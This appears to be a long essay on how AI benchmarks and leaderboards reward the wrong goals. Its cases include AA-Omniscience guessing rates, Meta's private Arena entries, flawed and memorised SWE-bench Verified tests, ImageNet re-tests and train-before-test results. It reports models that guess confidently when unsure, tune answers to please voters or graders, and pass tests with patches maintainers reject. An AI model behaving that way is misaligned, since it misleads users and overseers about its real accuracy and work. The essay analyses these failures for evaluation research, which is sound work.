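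Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

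The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. It is in effect a guessing rate, and it varies greatly between models.

| Company | Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | about 50% |
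| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |

The 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro figure is calculated from the 38-point drop reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The September figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October figures are from its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November figure is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Gaps of a few points mean little because the models ran at different effort settings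 and Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, but the gap between 4% and 59% is far too wide for these differences to explain.

Right-or-wrong marking also cannot explain why Google's and OpenAI's models differ in how often they guess, because the two companies compete on much the same benchmarks and face the same pressure. OpenAI faced that pressure throughout 2026, yet GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Artificial Analysis, was no less accurate. Designers evidently have a good deal of freedom over how much their models guess. Knowing about the incentive was not enough to stop OpenAI's models from guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and a year later one of the company's models was guessing on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

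The theory better explains the general trend. When AA-Omniscience was new in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. By autumn 2026 the best score was 44. The test also counts towards Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which now combines nine benchmarks, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI displayed its result on that index when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Designers therefore have a new commercial reason to reduce wrong answers. Guessing rates have fallen, as Kalai and colleagues would predict from such a change. But customers also complain about invented facts, which gives designers a reason to reduce them whether or not a benchmark counts them, and nobody has run the experiment that would separate the two causes.

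The guessing rate is informative only beside a model's accuracy, so a designer who competed on the rate alone would also be pursuing a wrong goal. When Artificial Analysis listed its results in autumn 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A program that always replied "I don't know" would get 0% and be useless. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers them all. On average, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of 20, but its guessing rate is 100%, because it gives a wrong answer rather than "I don't know" to every question it doesn't get right. Most people who ask casual questions would probably prefer this model to the program that always says "I don't know".

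### What wins a vote

Right-or-wrong marking is no help with a request for a wedding speech, which is why arenas use votes. LM Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now just called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for contests between pairs. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

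e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

The arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes and ranks the models by rating. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

This rule scores answers on first impressions. Users want an answer that is still good after they have acted on it, but a voter who has just asked about tax law or a rash usually cannot check either answer. Training for votes therefore favours answers that look good. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which draws on earlier research, people who rate answers often prefer confident and fluent ones to hedged or uncertain ones. Designers use such ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, so the reward model also tends to score confident and fluent answers higher. A language model trained on its predictions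 learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

That evidence concerns paid raters more than arena visitors. In 2024 the arena's operators examined its votes and found that the longer of two answers tended to win, whichever models had written them. They began to publish rankings adjusted for length and formatting. A longer answer may be more complete, so the adjustment can also take away credit that a model deserves. But a designer can gain some votes by making answers longer, which is much easier than making them more accurate.

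### Twenty-seven private entries from Meta

Companies can also raise their arena rank by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million arena contests among 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withhold the results they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

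Picking the highest-rated of many entries raises the published rating even if the entries are all equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues checked that luck matters in practice by entering two identical copies of a model, and one finished several places above the other.

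Meta's 27 versions presumably differed from one another. Choosing among them by their votes follows the same loop that Eureka used to choose reward functions for a robot arm, except that arena visitors supply the score. This selects for any style of answer that visitors like, and the advantage from that style persists after release, while any advantage from luck fades as the model collects new votes.

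Meta went further with Llama 4 and entered a different version in the arena from the one it released. The arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to appeal to human voters. If that version had been the better product, Meta would have had good reason to release it.

Companies also get training data from the arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7% between them. To test how much the data help, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This result does not show how much the same training would move a model in the live ranking, or whether the model became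 worse at anything else.

Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the arena, and they disclose this. They began investigating after noticing that the arena showed one of Cohere's open models to visitors less often than its commercial rivals. Their interest in the results is a reason to check the numbers, though much of the evidence is public. They want the arena to ban withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time.

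The arena's operators disputed the study. They said that they invited all companies to submit more models, and that the arena was not unfair to one company because another chose to test more. If the invitation was as open as they say, this answers the complaint about favouritism but not the one about selection. If every company tested 27 versions and published the best, the arena would be fair to all of them, but the ranking would still reward skill at pleasing voters and some luck.

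A ban on private testing would not remove luck from the rankings. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a company with a reasonable but uncertain chance of first place gains by entering near-copies of the same model, even if all entries are public and voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Each copy is another chance to rank first by luck, which is valuable because the top models are so closely matched. When the paper was written, the first-place model beat the twentieth-place model only 58% of the time, and most pairs of models had met between tens and hundreds of times. If two equally good models meet 100 times, the votes will split 55 to 45, or more unevenly, in over a third of cases.

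Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them. A company that enters the same model twice must rank one copy above the other, and if the lower-ranked copy scores higher by luck, both get the lower score. This removes nearly all the benefit of entering copies. But the method does not address what voters reward, because the proof defines a model's quality as its ability to win votes.

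### Tests that fail correct code

Software looks easier to score, because running a program can show whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts only if it passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

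OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, and in 2024 it paid software engineers to check 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each problem. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 the company stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the questions.

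OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. One test required a new function to be named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the problem did not describe. For example, the developers of one mathematics project had fixed three problems in a single patch, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

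The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI examined, all of which had given o3 trouble, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. But those 82 are concentrated among the problems on which the leading models were still competing. If hardly anyone can solve them honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and a model at 80.9% has almost nothing left to gain from getting better at programming.

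A model could score higher because it had seen the answers in training. The projects and their repairs are public, and companies train on them. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was added in version 4.1 of the project. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for at least some problems.

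Leaked answers and unfair tests make each other worse. A good programmer has a chance of passing a fair test without any leak. But if a test requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model usually has to have seen the name before to pass, so the benchmark rewards memory. A designer who trained a model on similar problems, with the test results as the reward, would teach it to guess what the hidden tests check for rather than do what users ask.

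OpenAI made this benchmark and also competed on it, so it had an interest in when to retire it. But others reached a similar view, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the benchmark, reviewers complained most often that the tests checked too little, so an unfinished repair could pass. The first audit had missed this fault, which it was unlikely to find because it examined only problems that a model had kept failing.

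### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

The maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, can best judge a patch. They want code that fixes the problem, doesn't break the rest of the project and makes sense to whoever has to change it later. Tests measure the first two imperfectly and don't measure the third.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, hired four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches for 95 problems. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, and most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model wrote each one.

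To account for how strict maintainers can be, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, compared with 35 points without it, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough.

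Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the reported problem, although every test had passed. METR had made the review easier by telling the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, which a project would normally expect. An earlier METR comparison used the organization's own staff as reviewers and covered one model and 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

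METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style, and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. METR therefore concludes only that a score of 60% on the benchmark does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems, not that the models were unable to write acceptable code. It also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but this result disappears when the comparison includes only the best models of their day.

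METR and OpenAI measured different things when they checked the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited, but it had deliberately chosen them from the problems with the most failures, and an unfair test does harm only when a model writes a correct patch that the test rejects. A benchmark can also wrongly reject some patches and wrongly accept others, and these errors do not cancel out. Its score can be too low because the tests demanded a particular name and too high because they ignored messy code, and readers can't detect either error from the score alone.

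It is harder to say how much of the messy code comes from training on tests. In METR's sample of 95 problems, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Yet METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models, and found that the step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 had mostly improved quality. As with guessing, companies that faced the same scoring rule produced models that behaved differently, so the rule did not force anyone to produce bad code. But Anthropic got almost no credit under the rule for producing better code, and a customer who chose by the benchmark would have thought the three models were nearly equal.

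All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. There are signs that the broader problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and reports that most user feedback was negative. This is one critic's impression, and it does not establish how OpenAI trained the model. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with.

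## How well benchmark rankings track what is wanted

A customer who reads that a model ranks second on a leaderboard still has to find out whether it would rank second on new questions of the same kind and on other tests, and whether it would do the customer's work better than the third-place model. The ranking can stay the same on new questions even if the third-place model would do the work better. For example, System A would probably be the most accurate again on a large set of new X-rays from the same source, but the hospital's doctors would still prefer System B.

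### New photographs for old tests

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures for almost ten years, and each team could see what had raised earlier scores. In theory, so much reuse can make a score meaningless. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, cite an attack that raises a score without any skill. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a designer submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet tends to score above 50% too. After *i* attempts at a test with *N* questions, the undeserved gain can grow in proportion to √(*i*/*N*), so a score may mean little once attempts far outnumber questions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and more papers than that report results on it.

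Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to find out whether reuse had spoiled the old ones. They took 2,000 pictures from the collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, the photo website behind ImageNet, and followed the original steps for choosing and labelling them. Then they tested a decade's worth of published systems. Scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

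| System | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The more accurate systems, which were mostly the later ones, tended to lose less accuracy on the new pictures. Each extra point on the old ImageNet pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If designers had gradually fitted their systems to the old pictures, the later systems should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the old pictures could still have inflated every system's score by the same amount, which their experiment could not detect.

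They think the new pictures were simply a little harder. Online workers had looked through candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues used the workers' choices to make three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change from original ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
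| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Scores differ about as much between the easiest and hardest test sets as between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet. A benchmark maker's choice of test set can therefore change every score by as much as years of progress did, and few readers would notice the choice.

Recht and colleagues use a simple model to show how harder pictures can lower every score and leave the order alone. Each system has a single level of skill, *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

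accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Take σ = 1 and two systems with skills of 1.5 and 0.5. When μ is 0, they score 86% and 64%. When μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 50%. The better system stays ahead and loses fewer points, as in the real results. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it works only because skill is a single number. If one system were better at dogs and the other at vehicles, a new mix of pictures could reverse their order.

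To explain why years of reuse did so little damage, Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly build on results that beat the record, which limits how much they learn about the test pictures. Another possible explanation is that researchers choose among systems produced by similar training methods from the same data, which leaves them few ways to exploit the test. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

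Rankings in prize contests seem to have stayed reliable too. Dehghani and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and found no significant overfitting from repeated testing in the classification contests. This is reassuring because Kaggle entrants compete openly for rank.

Rankings are less reliable when scores are close or the test is small. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of about 4,200 American families to predict how 15-year-olds were doing. The best model for school grades scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that when researchers redrew the test families at random, a different model came first for grades more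 than half the time.

Wrong labels can also change the rankings. Dehghani and colleagues cite a finding that about 6% of ImageNet test images have wrong labels, and that correcting such errors changes ranks mainly among systems with similar scores. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored systems with a new set of labels. Old and new scores rose together closely among the less accurate half of the systems, but less closely among the best. Several systems agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did. From then on, a designer could gain points by reproducing the benchmark's mistakes, so the benchmark was starting to reward the wrong goal.

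### A thousand classes that ImageNet lacks

Whereas Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet as closely as they could, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a very different dataset, ImageNot, to see whether researchers would have recognised the same advances if they had competed on it instead. ImageNot matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, but shares none of its classes. Its classes are also deliberately unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. A program picked the pictures from a huge collection of web images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked its choices, so many labels are wrong.

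Salaudeen and Hardt took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to more recent ones such as ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot with the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

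This is strong evidence against the idea that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced tricks that work only on ImageNet. But the nine designs all became popular, and a design that suited only one benchmark would have been less likely to do so. Both tests also score by accuracy, so if accuracy weights errors differently from how users would, both rankings share that fault. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to benchmarks as a way of tracking research progress, and warn against extending it to benchmarks as measures of ability.

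An ImageNet score is a much worse guide to how often a system will be right elsewhere. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from web images chosen by their captions. Systems trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new dataset, LAIONet, because ImageNet's makers had people look at each picture before accepting it, which favoured simple, stereotypical views of an object. A caption reveals less about the picture, so choosing by caption lets in more of the variety that a system meets in use.

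### Change the tasks and the winner changes

The ImageNot result concerns one kind of task, but many benchmarks combine several, and their makers could reasonably have chosen others. Dehghani and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, which averages eight language tasks. They ranked about 55 models on every possible subset of the tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

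A benchmark for image systems gave similar results. It has 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. Each group had a different winner among the 32 models tested. Single-task rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, a test of models that handle long inputs, the overall leader did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues examined separately.

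Average scores favor models that do fairly well at everything, and they can give a low rank to a model that is excellent at one thing. Some users may want an all-rounder, but a company that needs a system to read medical scans should look only at the medical tasks. Even if each test is good, treating the average as a measure of general ability is misleading, because the choice of tasks decides much of the result.

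These findings are compatible with ImageNot's stable order. Salaudeen and Hardt compared designs with a wide range of accuracies on the same kind of task, after retraining each on the new data. Dehghani and colleagues examined which of many strong models would come first as the tasks changed. A ranking can reliably reflect large differences between models even when first place, which gets the most publicity, is almost arbitrary.

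The choice of tasks can also influence what designers build. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of GLUE's tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This favours models that process the texts together, which is often too slow for large-scale use. Other equally practical tasks might have encouraged a different kind of model. That would be a case of competition leading designers towards the wrong goal, but Dehghani and colleagues infer it from the tasks and do not show what designers would otherwise have built.

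### A lead that vanished after equal preparation

Designers can also prepare their models for some tests more than for others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this had distorted comparisons between language models. They tested 56 base models (models without the later fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems.

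One study divided models into those trained before and after November 2023, because reports on newer models had begun to describe practices that might amount to training on the test task. Some designers had added worked questions and answers to the pretraining data. Others, including the makers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had tried different mixtures of data and compared the benchmark scores.

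Newer models might score higher just because their designers spent more on pretraining. To separate the two effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + noise

*C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point below which models do no better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation.

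Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, a method known as train-before-test or tune-before-test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the lead disappeared.

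| Test | Newer models' lead | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows help rule out leaked questions as the main cause. ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options and had the model pick one, a large lead appeared. The questions had not changed, so the newer models must have been better at multiple choice. Conversely, when the researchers scored MMLU without listed options, the newer models' lead shrank to almost nothing.

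In one experiment, extra training on the test task put a group of older models 9 points ahead of copies without it on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further training removed the difference.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation can decide a ranking. It also shows that designers adjust their training to resemble the tests, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this misconduct and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Whether the designers chose a wrong goal depends on what else the practice improved. Picking one of four listed answers is of little use to someone who asks a chatbot an open question, but practice at solving mathematics problems may well be useful.

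Giving every model the same preparation before testing can also hide a real advantage. Most people use a model without training it further, so a model that can already solve problems serves them better than one that could learn to after 600,000 examples. Some newer models also took much less compute to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size, after a similar amount of pretraining. A comparison at equal pretraining does not count the smaller size as an advantage.

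The adjusted scores are more useful to a company that plans to adapt a base model to its own work. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of the Llama 2 and Pythia families, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well relative to how much pretraining they had received. A company that chose by the original ranking would have ruled out Pythia because of a weakness that a little training could fix.

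### Reasoning models and their base models

The 56 models came out before designers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, asked whether the gains from such training also come from familiarity with the test. Extra training on a separate set of examples is an unreliable way to check, because the choice of examples changed one small model's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, by more than 16 points.

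Wang and Heckel's method needs only one question with a known answer, which the model uses to practise the format. The model then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly without seeing the right answers, and is rewarded when an answer matches its most frequent one. This could fit the model to those particular questions, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same on both halves.

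They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the extra training, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of them. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task. That is plausible for the small models they tested, but the preparation they gave the models is itself reinforcement learning. Their result shows that the base model could reach similar scores with little outside help, but the fine-tuned versions may still have gained something, because someone who downloads the base model gets it without that preparation. The exception also shows that equal preparation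 does not erase every difference.

If training improves reasoning in general, scores should rise on subjects that were not its target. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares four models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. Three of them show how much the results differ:

| Benchmark | Model 1 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84% → 89% | 46% → 80% | 8% → 77% |
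| MedQA (medicine) | 26% → 24% | 27% → 3% | 40% → 36% |
| LegalBench (law) | 59% → 60% | 61% → 34% | 55% → 53% |
| FinBen (finance) | 52% → 55% | 32% → 18% | 62% → 52% |
| TabFact (checking statements against tables) | 67% → 69% | 64% → 7% | 65% → 69% |

All three models improved at mathematics. Model 1 also improved slightly on most other subjects, while Model 4 got worse at finance and medicine. Model 3 improved on most programming tests but did far worse on the other four benchmarks in the table. It probably retained its knowledge of medicine and law. TabFact consists of true-or-false questions, so blind guessing would get about half of them right, and a score of 7% suggests that the model mostly stopped answering in a form that the scoring program accepted. Users might also find such answers unhelpful, or they might understand them easily. A designer who looked only at mathematics scores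 would have missed the declines in Models 3 and 4, but the results do not show that anyone trained these models to raise their rank.

### From a score to a decision

People draw quite different conclusions from the same score, and some need much more support than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a method from educational testing to make this explicit. They write

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

which means that the measurements *M* of a set of models *F*, together with the assumptions *A*, justify the inference *I*. The more ambitious the inference, the more assumptions it needs, and a single false one can undo it. The table applies their conditions to the claim that System A is the best X-ray reader.

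| Inference from System A's first place | What has to be true | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It would rank first on more images of the same kind | The test images are independent of the system, come at random from one source and are numerous enough | Probably, if there are enough images |
| It would rank first on other benchmarks for the task | Results are stable across related problems and data, and informative about other scoring rules | No. With *c* = 10, System B comes first |
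| It is the best at the task itself | The benchmark describes the task, its images represent the cases that matter, and its scoring rule reflects success | No, if the task is to get patients treated in time |
| The hospital should buy it | The rule for choosing reflects what each outcome is worth, is fair to all groups and has no harmful wider effects | No. It misses 30 of 50 patients |

Construct validity mostly concerns the second and third rows. ImageNet does fairly well on the second as long as people draw conclusions about rank, not accuracy. It is weaker on the third. Its main contest let a system name five possible labels for each picture and counted the answer as right if one of them matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that answers with that breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full marks. One that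 answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog in a street. This is a fault in the test, and it would lead to a wrong goal only if a designer built a system to make wild guesses because they score well.

Competition matters most in the fourth row. A benchmark that is a slightly poor guide when one hospital consults it can become a worse one when all hospitals do, because every company then has a reason to set *c* to 1.

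### When rank is not enough

Even a correct ranking may not give buyers the information they need. A hospital that already has radiologists needs to know how many collapsed lungs a system will miss, and whether the best system available is good enough to use. The ImageNet studies are discouraging here because accuracy, unlike the rankings, did not carry over to new data.

A leaderboard can make the top model look like a success even when it predicts poorly. The Fragile Families Challenge compared 160 models on predictions similar to those public agencies use to decide who gets help. The winners predicted so poorly that Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the results as a caution against relying on such predictions. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones.

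The low scores do not prove that young people's lives are unpredictable either. The goal of predicting them was sensible, but the models lacked the data to reach it. The surveys recorded nearly 13,000 facts about each family, but there were few families to learn from, and some important facts were missing. Researchers later interviewed 40 children and their families. One girl had done better at school than the models predicted, thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

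Scores can also agree well with what people want. In CASP, a contest that began in 1994, entrants predict the shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for models that had far outperformed all earlier methods in the contest. The prize shows that experts outside machine learning valued what the score rewarded, though a prize does not measure usefulness. Biologists want to know a protein's shape, and the score measures how close a prediction comes to it, an advantage that few language benchmarks share.

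In weather forecasting, benchmark rankings partly track what is wanted. Energy companies use forecasts of wind and sunshine to plan how much backup power they need, so a more accurate forecast is worth money to them. But an average error over many days would not show whether the largest errors fall on the days when power is short. A company with its own record of costs could check this, and might rank the forecasting systems differently.

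A medical benchmark gave one model a score that was too low. Wang and Heckel tested a base model on MIMIC-CDM, which requires a diagnosis based on a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The model did badly when tested directly, but after practice with the format it was about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that relied on the first score would have rejected a model that it could have adapted. The second score still does not show whether patients would recover sooner.

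In software, by contrast, the scores were too high, as maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Netflix had a more accurate program, but the improvement did not justify the work of running it. In both cases the score failed to measure usefulness in practice, but neither case is enough to show that a designer chose the wrong goal. The CARLA contest is stronger evidence of that, because designers knowingly stopped their cars early to get a better score.

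## Checking the stated goal apart from the score

The teams that stopped their cars early in the CARLA contest did so deliberately, but a designer who keeps whichever reward function scores best may set the wrong goal without knowing it. A fault in the reward won't lower the score if the scoring has the same fault. Designers therefore need ways to check a goal that don't depend on the benchmark.

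### Eight questions about a reward function

Knox and colleagues compared a crash with staying parked as part of eight checks they propose for any reward function. Failing some of these checks proves that the reward is faulty, while failing the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for a result | Fault |
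| Order of outcomes | The reward puts two outcomes in an order that people agree is wrong | Fault |
| Risk | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | Fault |
| Loopholes | A trained system keeps doing something undesirable that raises its reward | Fault |
| Missing results | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | Warning |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same result | Warning |
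| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to make a system perform better | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The published account omits details such as the length of a time step or what ends a trial | Warning |

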